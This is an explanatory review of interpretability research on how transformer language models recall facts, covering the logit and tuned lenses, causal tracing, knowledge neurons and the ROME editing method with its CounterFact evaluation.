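When the prompt itself states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the model does not need to recall it. The lens then gives "Warsaw" as the top prediction from layer 16, three layers earlier than when the prompt leaves the fact out, and "Poland" is never the top prediction.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether feed-forward layers matter less for such questions by removing them in groups, starting from the top of the model. With 24 layers removed, BLOOM's accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, on the version of the colour task that requires a capital letter. It fell by only 17% on the version where the model could copy the colour from the prompt unchanged. The two versions differ only in whether the solved example uses "Silver" or "silver".

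Adding a capital letter is very different from recalling a fact about the world. The experiment on capital cities is more relevant, and all six models also stayed accurate much longer there when the prompt contained the answer. But including the answer also makes the question much easier, and models may lose less accuracy on easy questions no matter what is removed.

### Questions with several right answers

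Many factual questions have more than one right answer. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only cases where all three answers were correct.

| Question | Subjects | All correct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All correct, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
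| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

The low figures for songs and films are partly due to obscure subjects and strict scoring. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the list had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

Yan and Jia projected the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer to the vocabulary, rather than the whole stream. They used the same normalising factor for every layer, taken from the stream at the final layer, to make scores comparable across layers. They then tracked the scores of the subject and of the first token of each answer.

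When a model has listed Beijing and Shanghai and is about to add Guangzhou, attention in the middle layers mainly raises the score of "China" at the last position. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers raise the scores of all three cities, including the two already named. From about layer 28 of 32, attention gives the earlier answers negative scores, and the feed-forward layers lower their scores too. The model thus recalls the whole set at each step, then removes the answers it has already used.

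To find out what the feed-forward layers depend on, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the subject. The feed-forward layers then gave all three answers lower scores, so part of their contribution relies on information that attention brings from the subject. Blocking attention to the earlier answers weakened the suppression of those answers, as expected. It also lowered the feed-forward scores of the answers still to come, so the model uses "Beijing" as a further clue to "Guangzhou". In a separate patching test, they added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers and then restored clean layer outputs. Restoring them at the most effective places raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.55 in both cases.

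These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Merullo and colleagues, who saw no sign of the subject when a relation was not one-to-one, because the two studies measured different things. Attention can add to the score of "China" without making it the top token in the stream. The studies also used different models, and Yan and Jia used only one prompt wording for each model and type of question.

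Yan and Jia also point out a difficulty that applies to every study of this kind. A feed-forward layer that raises the score for "Guangzhou" may be retrieving the city from its weights or amplifying something an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, and the scores look the same in both cases.

### When the lens misleads

The logit lens works well on GPT-2, but on some other models it fails for most of the network. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, it gives no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a variant that still applies the model's last layer. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token is often just the input token at that position in more than half the layers.

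The likely cause, which Geva and colleagues suspected in 2020, is that these layers use different coordinates from the last one. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the software that accompanies the 2023 paper, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. If one layer rotated every vector and the next layer compensated for the rotation, the model would work just as well, but the lens would produce nonsense between them.

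The lens can distort a reading even when it looks plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text, both for the lens and for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens favours some tokens over others, whatever the text. If a city rises in the ranking between two layers, part of the rise may come from a change in this bias.

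Later layers may also overwrite the top token, as Lincroft and colleagues warned. Merullo and colleagues asked the 24-layer GPT-2 for the capital of Poland without giving it a solved example. "Poland" was the top token for five layers near the end, as if the model were about to turn it into "Warsaw". In the last layer the top token became "The", and the model wrote "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". When they replaced the late feed-forward outputs with the saved capital-city vector, the model answered 33.0% of such questions directly with the city, up from 5.6%.

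The lens also shows only single tokens, so a high score for "San" could mean San Francisco, San Diego or San Antonio, and a name that begins with a rare fragment may be hard to recognise. Splitting words into tokens also affects the updates. GPT-2 has one token for "purple" but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so a vector that adds a capital letter would have to turn "purple" into "Pur", a fragment that many other words share. Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words that stay whole when capitalised with 100 that split, and found that the vector worked less well on the words that split. Later researchers have extended the lens to whole names.

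### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for the change of directions by training a small translator for each layer. Before the projection, the translator multiplies the stream by a matrix A and adds a vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The matrix A can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector b can undo a shift. Each layer has its own A and b, while the language model stays unchanged. Training starts with a translator that leaves its input unchanged and adjusts it until the prediction is as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the target is that output, whether or not it is correct, training does not push the translator to learn facts that the model lacks.

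On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, with lower perplexity in every model family tested and far less bias towards particular tokens. It also gave intelligible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the top answer to a multiple-choice question stopped changing, and the point in training at which the model had settled on that answer. Answers learned later in training should take more layers to appear. The two measures agreed better in 8 of 11 tasks when the layer was measured with the tuned lens rather than the logit lens. In one task the correlation was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

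A trained decoder can pick up information that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that the tuned lens relied on most, then erased them one at a time in the model. In layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction whose erasure had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model's output.

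For questions like the one about Poland, though, the tuned lens may show less of the process. It is trained to predict the model's final answer, so once a state contains enough information to predict "Warsaw", the tuned lens should output "Warsaw", even if the logit lens would still output "Poland". The translator may then be doing part of the computation that the model does in layer 19. The tuned lens is better for finding how early one could predict the answer than for finding which layer produces it.

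### Which hidden states can become words

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) suggests that there is a reason for middle layers to keep their content away from the directions that the output matrix reads. Oskin trained 12-layer models the same size as the smallest GPT-2, projected what each attention and feed-forward layer added to the stream, and measured its angle to the model's final scores. At 0°, the addition points straight at the final prediction, and at 90° it has no bearing on it. The angle for attention stayed between 75° and 96° in every layer. For feed-forward layers, it stayed near 85° until the last four layers, then fell to about 55°. On average, the model's final choice reached the top of the ranking and stayed there after layer 9, but at 39% of positions this happened only after the last layer.

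In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly always close to 90° apart, so the angles alone are weak evidence. For stronger evidence, Oskin took the vectors that attention mixes and rotated them 10° towards the output directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with the others, the ratio was only 1.05. His explanation is that attention averages vectors from many positions, which would blur their predictions together if those vectors already pointed at particular tokens.

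Oskin also tested whether the last layers rotate existing content towards the output or add new content. A rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the residual stream across those layers, so most of the answer is newly added. This fits the update that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". But his models were small, and he measured them on ordinary web text, where few predictions require a fact.

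Another approach looks for states that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the Jacobian lens for this purpose and described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which give the change in each output for a small change in each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), the lens measures how an internal activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. Unlike the logit lens, which ignores the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens accounts for what those layers usually do with a given activation. Because it covers eventual outputs, it should also detect concepts that the model will mention only several words later.

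Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations that the tool finds the J-space. They compare it to the brain's "global workspace". In that neuroscientific theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent of the research, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to that exchange.

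If the comparison is right, "Poland" could be in the J-space while the model answers the question, but the step that turns it into "Warsaw" could happen in the automatic processing outside the J-space. The average over contexts also doesn't determine what happens in a particular run, so an activation that usually leads the model to mention Poland may have no effect on its answer to this question.

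## Causal tracing and the city of the Space Needle

The logit lens shows what a decoder can read from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. Causal tracing tests whether it does. Meng and colleagues developed this form of activation patching in 2022 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject, restored one internal state, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

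### Three runs on one prompt

Their example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers save the hidden state at every position and layer.

The noisy run adds random numbers to the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le" before the first layer. The numbers come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. The other words stay intact, so the model still has the context about a downtown but can't identify the landmark.

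The third run starts with the same noisy embeddings, but at one position and one layer, the researchers replace the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run. Everything after that runs normally, so later layers can use the clean state and carry its information to other positions.

Two differences summarise the runs for an object o:

total effect = P(o) in the clean run − P(o) in the noisy run

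indirect effect of a state = P(o) with that state restored − P(o) in the noisy run

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is the part of that loss that one clean state wins back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the noisy run. The total effect is 0.70. Restoring single states might then give these results:

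| Restored state | P("Seattle") | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Space", layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "le", layer 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "le", layer 15 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "downtown", layer 15 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| "downtown", last layer | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The last row always equals the total effect, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The third row is more informative, because it shows that restoring one vector in the middle of the model, three tokens before the end of the prompt, recovers almost two-thirds of the total effect.

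### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements built from CounterFact, using ten noise samples for each. They included only facts for which GPT-2 XL's own continuation contained the right object before any other capitalised word. The right object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the noisy ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

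Two regions had large indirect effects. The late site is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where a strong effect is unsurprising. The early site, which Meng and colleagues present as a discovery, is in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring the single state there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect.

The effect varies across statements. When the researchers picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each statement, the average probability rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the noisy run. For some subjects, the last token hardly matters. The state at "Windows" determines the model's answer about who made Windows Media Player, and the state at "Mitsubishi" determines its answer about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token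 is "Madame", which suggests that the model infers the answer from a French title. In another case, no part of the name matters much, and the model seems to predict that a musician plays the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt.

### Restoring ten layers at once

A hidden state contains everything the layers so far have added, so its indirect effect does not separate the contribution of feed-forward layers from that of attention. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of each kind of layer separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive outputs at a time.

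| Ten clean outputs restored | Position | Peak indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

Feed-forward layers account for most of the effect at the early site, while attention accounts for most of it at the late site. Restoring the best run of ten feed-forward outputs for each statement raised the probability of the correct answer to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% with uncorrupted input.

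The window also makes the peak look sharper. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda restored each feed-forward output in GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the same layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the peak in the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. The two would be equal if the layers acted independently. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

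They suggest two explanations. The layers in a window may jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone, which would be a real finding about the model. Alternatively, a window may simply keep more noisy information out of the stream. In either case, a peak plotted at layer 17 describes layers 13 to 22 together, not layer 17 alone.

### Severing the feed-forward path

A high indirect effect at "le" after layer 5 could mean that the state already holds the answer, or that it holds the full name and later layers look up the answer. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues saved the output of every feed-forward layer at the last subject token in the noisy run. They then restored the clean state at one layer and forced the feed-forward layers at that token to give their saved outputs. This kept those layers from responding to the restored state, while attention still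 ran normally.

Suppose that restoring the clean state of "le" after layer 5 normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.40, but only to 0.12 with the feed-forward path severed. Nearly all of the increase then depends on later feed-forward layers processing that state. If restoring it after layer 25 raises the probability to 0.50 normally and 0.48 with the path severed, the feed-forward layers after that point contribute little to the increase.

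Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the measured averages. States in the lowest layers lost their effect when the feed-forward path was severed, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Severing attention at the same token produced no similar change. This is stronger evidence for the feed-forward layers than the map of indirect effects, because it shows that the feed-forward layers in between must still process the clean name.

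However, the feed-forward layers stay active during the test and add vectors computed from a scrambled name. These vectors may point towards a wrong city or nothing recognisable, and this interference could cause part of the loss. The test also severs all the feed-forward layers at the token together, so its results cannot tie a particular fact to any one layer.

### What a restored answer proves

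A high indirect effect does not show where a fact is stored. In a prompt with a single-token subject, such as "The capital of France is", the noise affects only the embedding of "France". Restoring that embedding removes all the noise, so its indirect effect equals the total effect. But the embedding comes before every feed-forward layer and only has to identify the country. The weights that link France to Paris could be in any layer above it.

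The same reasoning applies to the early site. A clean state at "le" restores "Seattle" if it contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce the answer, with the words "is in downtown" intact. The state might contain the city, a description of the tower from which later layers derive the city, or just the assembled name. Even if the state after layer 15 contains the city, any layer up to 15 could have added it.

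Descriptions of the method often blur this distinction. An appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces causal tracing as a way to identify where a network stores facts, although the three runs don't measure storage. It then concludes, more accurately, that the method helps identify which parts of a representation are sufficient to retrieve the right output.

A state that is sufficient to restore the answer may not be necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching clean states into a corrupted run is not symmetric with patching corrupted states into a clean run. If a model has two routes to a fact, restoring one may bring the answer back, while damaging only one may leave the answer unchanged.

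Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token receive a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. The traces alone do not establish this. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. They tested the hypothesis by editing the weights of one layer.

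### Noise or another landmark

The result of a trace depends on how the researcher damages the subject. Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, instead of three times as much, the total effect was too small to trace. Uniform noise and noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings both worked, but gave smaller effects. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the early site stayed at the last subject token, so its importance is not just a result of being the last damaged position.

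Zhang and Nanda made a larger change by swapping the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data and restored five feed-forward outputs at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

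Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and so disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the subject. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern but switched to "John". Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the model's performance after the swap, but only about half of it after noise.

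Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, but they do not call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. Noise also removes more information than a swap does. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both European landmarks, so swapping one for the other removes only what distinguishes them, while noise also removes the fact that the subject is a landmark. The extra height of the noise peak may come partly from the model recovering this general information.

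### Probability or logits

The measure of success also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared two measures, the probability of the right answer and the logit difference. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, such as "Rome" when the question is which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

Probabilities and logits can disagree because softmax is not linear. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible outputs, and the logit of "Paris" is 4 below that of "Rome". The probability of "Paris" is then about 2%. Closing half the gap raises it to 12%, and closing the rest raises it to 50%. The two steps are equally large in logits, but the second adds almost four times as much probability. Measuring probability therefore exaggerates the effect of restoring a state that closes most of the gap and understates the effect of restoring one that closes less of it.

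For each measure, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the tokens in the middle of the subject.

| Damage to the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens of the name had a larger total effect than the last one, so the importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if the damage has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, it can't be used to detect components that push the answer down further. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for these reasons.

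### Noise on the relation

The early site appears when researchers add noise to the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the words for the relation, such as "is a citizen of" in the prompt "Marco Reus is a citizen of".

For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the indirect effect at the last relation token averaged 2.23 points across layers, and no other kind of position exceeded 0.06. The effect at the last relation token was 3.15 points in GPT-J but only 0.06 in Llama-2, where the effect at other positions was 0.01 or 0.02.

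These figures do not show that the subject tokens are unimportant. In the prompt about Marco Reus, the name comes first, so adding noise to the relation tokens does not change the name's hidden states. Restoring those states therefore has no effect, regardless of what information they contain. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, so the strong effects there overlap with the late site.

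Liu and colleagues add that feed-forward outputs at this token matter from the early to the middle-late layers. They used the logit lens to find the top 50 tokens at this position and counted how many were possible answers to the relation, whatever the subject. In GPT-2 XL this share rose until about layer 36, and blocking feed-forward layers reduced it much more than blocking attention. This effect resembles the update in Merullo and colleagues' experiment that raised the scores of capitals as a group.

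Yan and Jia ran a patching test on questions with several right answers, and their results also pointed to feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt. Feed-forward outputs had the strongest effects in the early layers at the subject and in the late layers at the last token, while the effect of attention at the last token peaked in the middle layers.

### Other transformers

Meng and colleagues found both sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In these models, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token was more important than in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that it may have to gather the subject's name within a layer or two because the models have fewer layers.

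The same ambiguity affects a larger comparison by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025). *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* traced 17 models, using 100 facts that the model answered correctly. Most GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early feed-forward site. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects at the last subject token. A DeepSeek model built on LLaMA showed no clear effect of this kind, so the difference seems to come from the base model.

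The severed-path test gave a conflicting result. For each model, Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the indirect effects were most concentrated and measured how much the effect fell.

| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

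On this test, Qwen depends on its feed-forward layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention because information can take other routes around a severed layer. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive early attention layers in Qwen to zero, far fewer of the model's top predictions were words related to the subject. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

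Another explanation fits all three results. A clean attention output in an early layer brings the rest of the undamaged name to the last subject token, which would explain why restoring that output has a large effect. Once a restored state already contains the name, severing attention has little effect. Blocking early attention leaves the model with only a fragment of the name, so it cannot find words related to the subject. On this account, attention in Qwen assembles the name within a few layers, and the feed-forward layers could still hold the facts.

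*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that feed-forward layers play the main role in Qwen's factual recall, with early attention playing a secondary one. The paper mainly studies masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words and can use text on both sides of a gap. Two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, had the same early feed-forward site as the ordinary language models in the comparison. Their peak was weaker, even among facts to which the models gave similar probabilities, so their recall may be more spread out.

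In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) repeated the traces and the severed-path test on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The difference between severing feed-forward layers and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10, and they edited facts in those layers.

### A model without feed-forward layers

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried the method on Mamba, which is not a transformer and has neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers. Each Mamba layer has two paths. One brings in information from earlier tokens through a running state, and the other is a gate that controls how much of that information passes. An output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

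"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" followed Zhang and Nanda's advice and swapped subjects, for example Pelé for Michael Jordan in a prompt about the sport he played. It also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery. Over 400 facts, Mamba-2.8b had both an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. The two sites were sharply separated by layer. States up to layer 46 had strong effects only at the last subject token, and the effect at the final token jumped to 1 after that layer.

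The path that carries information between tokens had strong effects only at the late site, like attention in a transformer, but Sharma and colleagues found no counterpart to the feed-forward layers. The gate's effect was somewhat greater at the early site but very weak even there, and the output of the whole block mattered at both sites. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, feed-forward outputs had effects at the early site but not the late one.

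When they repeated the severed-path test at the last subject token, severing any of Mamba's paths reduced the effect of states below about layer 27. Severing the block's whole output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the path between tokens. An early site can therefore exist in a model without feed-forward layers, so finding one in a transformer is not enough to show that its feed-forward layers store the facts.

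## Editing a fact to test where it is stored

Causal tracing replaces hidden states but does not change the weights, so it gives only indirect evidence about storage. Editing changes the weights. If certain weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing them should change the model's answer about the tower's location, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks.

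### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried this with individual neurons. They studied the base version of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons. In the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ____", they looked for the neurons at the blank that help the model predict "Dublin".

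Their method scores each neuron separately. Let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is a, and let a₀ be its normal activation. The score adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to a₀:

score = a₀ ∫₀¹ P′(t a₀) dt

They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Worked out exactly, it equals P(a₀) − P(0), the probability lost by switching off that neuron alone.

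A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of the prompt instead of the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings per relation and kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum for each prompt. They then kept only the neurons that most of the prompts shared, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it for each relation until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore largely a result of the procedure and does not show that BERT stores a fact in so few.

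Across 27,738 facts, the method selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons for Dublin may therefore respond to questions about capitals in general.

The researchers then set the selected activations to zero or doubled them. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen only for their high activation.

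| Change to the neurons | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The figures are average relative changes in the probability of the right answer. A fall of 29% would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, so the right answer usually keeps most of its probability. Some fall was also inevitable, because the score used to select the neurons measures nearly the same effect.

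Dai and colleagues ran a more informative test on new text. They collected web pages that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, and blanked out the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on this text, against 0.019 on text that mentions only the subject and −0.018 on random text. In the other two sets the blanks replaced random words, so part of the difference may come from the kind of word that is missing. But even among texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city, and hardly at all to one that only advertised a visit.

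Finally, Dai and colleagues edited BERT's weights. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer was no longer the top prediction in 48.5%. When they edited random neurons instead, these figures were 0% and 4.7%. They also tried to erase a whole relation by setting the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity on the erased relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised it by only 1.1% on other relations. Erasing work locations had a larger side effect, raising perplexity by 141.2% on that relation and 10.1% on others.

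An edit may have few side effects because it did very little. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for knowledge neurons in models that also process images. In its experiments, suppressing the neurons selected by an earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge, but it also had less effect on the target fact.

### A matrix as an associative memory

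Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits a whole feed-forward layer instead of a few neurons. Their traces had pointed to middle layers at the last subject token, so they tested whether changing one of these layers could insert a new fact.

ROME changes only the layer's second matrix, W. W takes the list of all the neurons' activations as input, and its output is what the layer adds to the residual stream. In the formulas below, the key k is this whole list and the value v is the whole output, so they differ from a single neuron's key vector and value vector. For the Space Needle, the key is the list of activations at "le".

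A linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s, stores many pairs of keys and values in one matrix, so that Wk is close to v for every pair. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has given W the smallest possible squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

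W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Now we want to store a new pair, k\* and v\*. The new matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. The standard method for such a problem uses a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and looks for the point where the derivative of this expression is zero:

L = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

Differentiating with respect to Ŵ gives

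Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation removes V, which nobody knows. With C = K Kᵀ, what remains is

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse on the right gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the layer's current output, and the denominator is a single number. The edit adds a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix, to the layer's weights. C, the second-moment matrix of the keys, records which activations tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text, so they did not need to list the facts already in the layer.

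The formula also determines the side effects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = s(k) (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Every input receives the same correction, scaled by s(k), which measures how similar the input's key k is to the edited key k\* and equals 1 when k = k\*.

### The edit in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for this key, so the correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

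It now returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as required. The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to k\*, so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with k\*, so it receives 0.6 of the correction, which changes its output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

C can reduce this interference. Suppose that many stored keys point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that C has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.676, −0.432), and the results change:

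| Key | Before the edit | After, C = identity | After, many keys near (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The common key now receives only 9% of the correction, but the output for the rarer key (0, 1), which was safe before, changes considerably. Real keys have thousands of entries, which makes it much easier for an edit to avoid affecting the common keys.

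### Choosing the new key and value

To get k\* for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the activations at the last subject token.

To get v\*, it searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. The weights change only afterwards, when the formula inserts the pair.

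ROME can therefore succeed without locating the old fact. Its search can find any vector that makes the remaining layers produce "Paris", including one strong enough to outweigh evidence for Seattle from other layers. A successful edit shows that the layer can store a new association, but it is weaker evidence that the layer stored the original one.

### CounterFact and ROME's scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to distinguish a changed fact from a memorised sentence. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false object that the model should initially find less likely. Three measures apply after the edit:

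- **Efficacy** is the share of edited prompts for which the false object has a higher probability than the true one.
- **Generalisation** is the same share for paraphrases of the prompt, two per record.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, ten per record, for which the true object is still more likely than the false one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Fine-tuning trains one layer on the new fact in the ordinary way, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change. MEND uses a second network trained to predict suitable weight changes.

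| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model often gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too, while constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the model. ROME did well on all three measures and scored 91.5 overall on GPT-J.

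These scores somewhat overstate an edit's success, because the false object only has to become more probable than the true one, even if the model would still answer with something else. The edited prompt and its paraphrases differ more when measured by the difference between the two objects' probabilities. After ROME, this difference averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but 62.7 on paraphrases.

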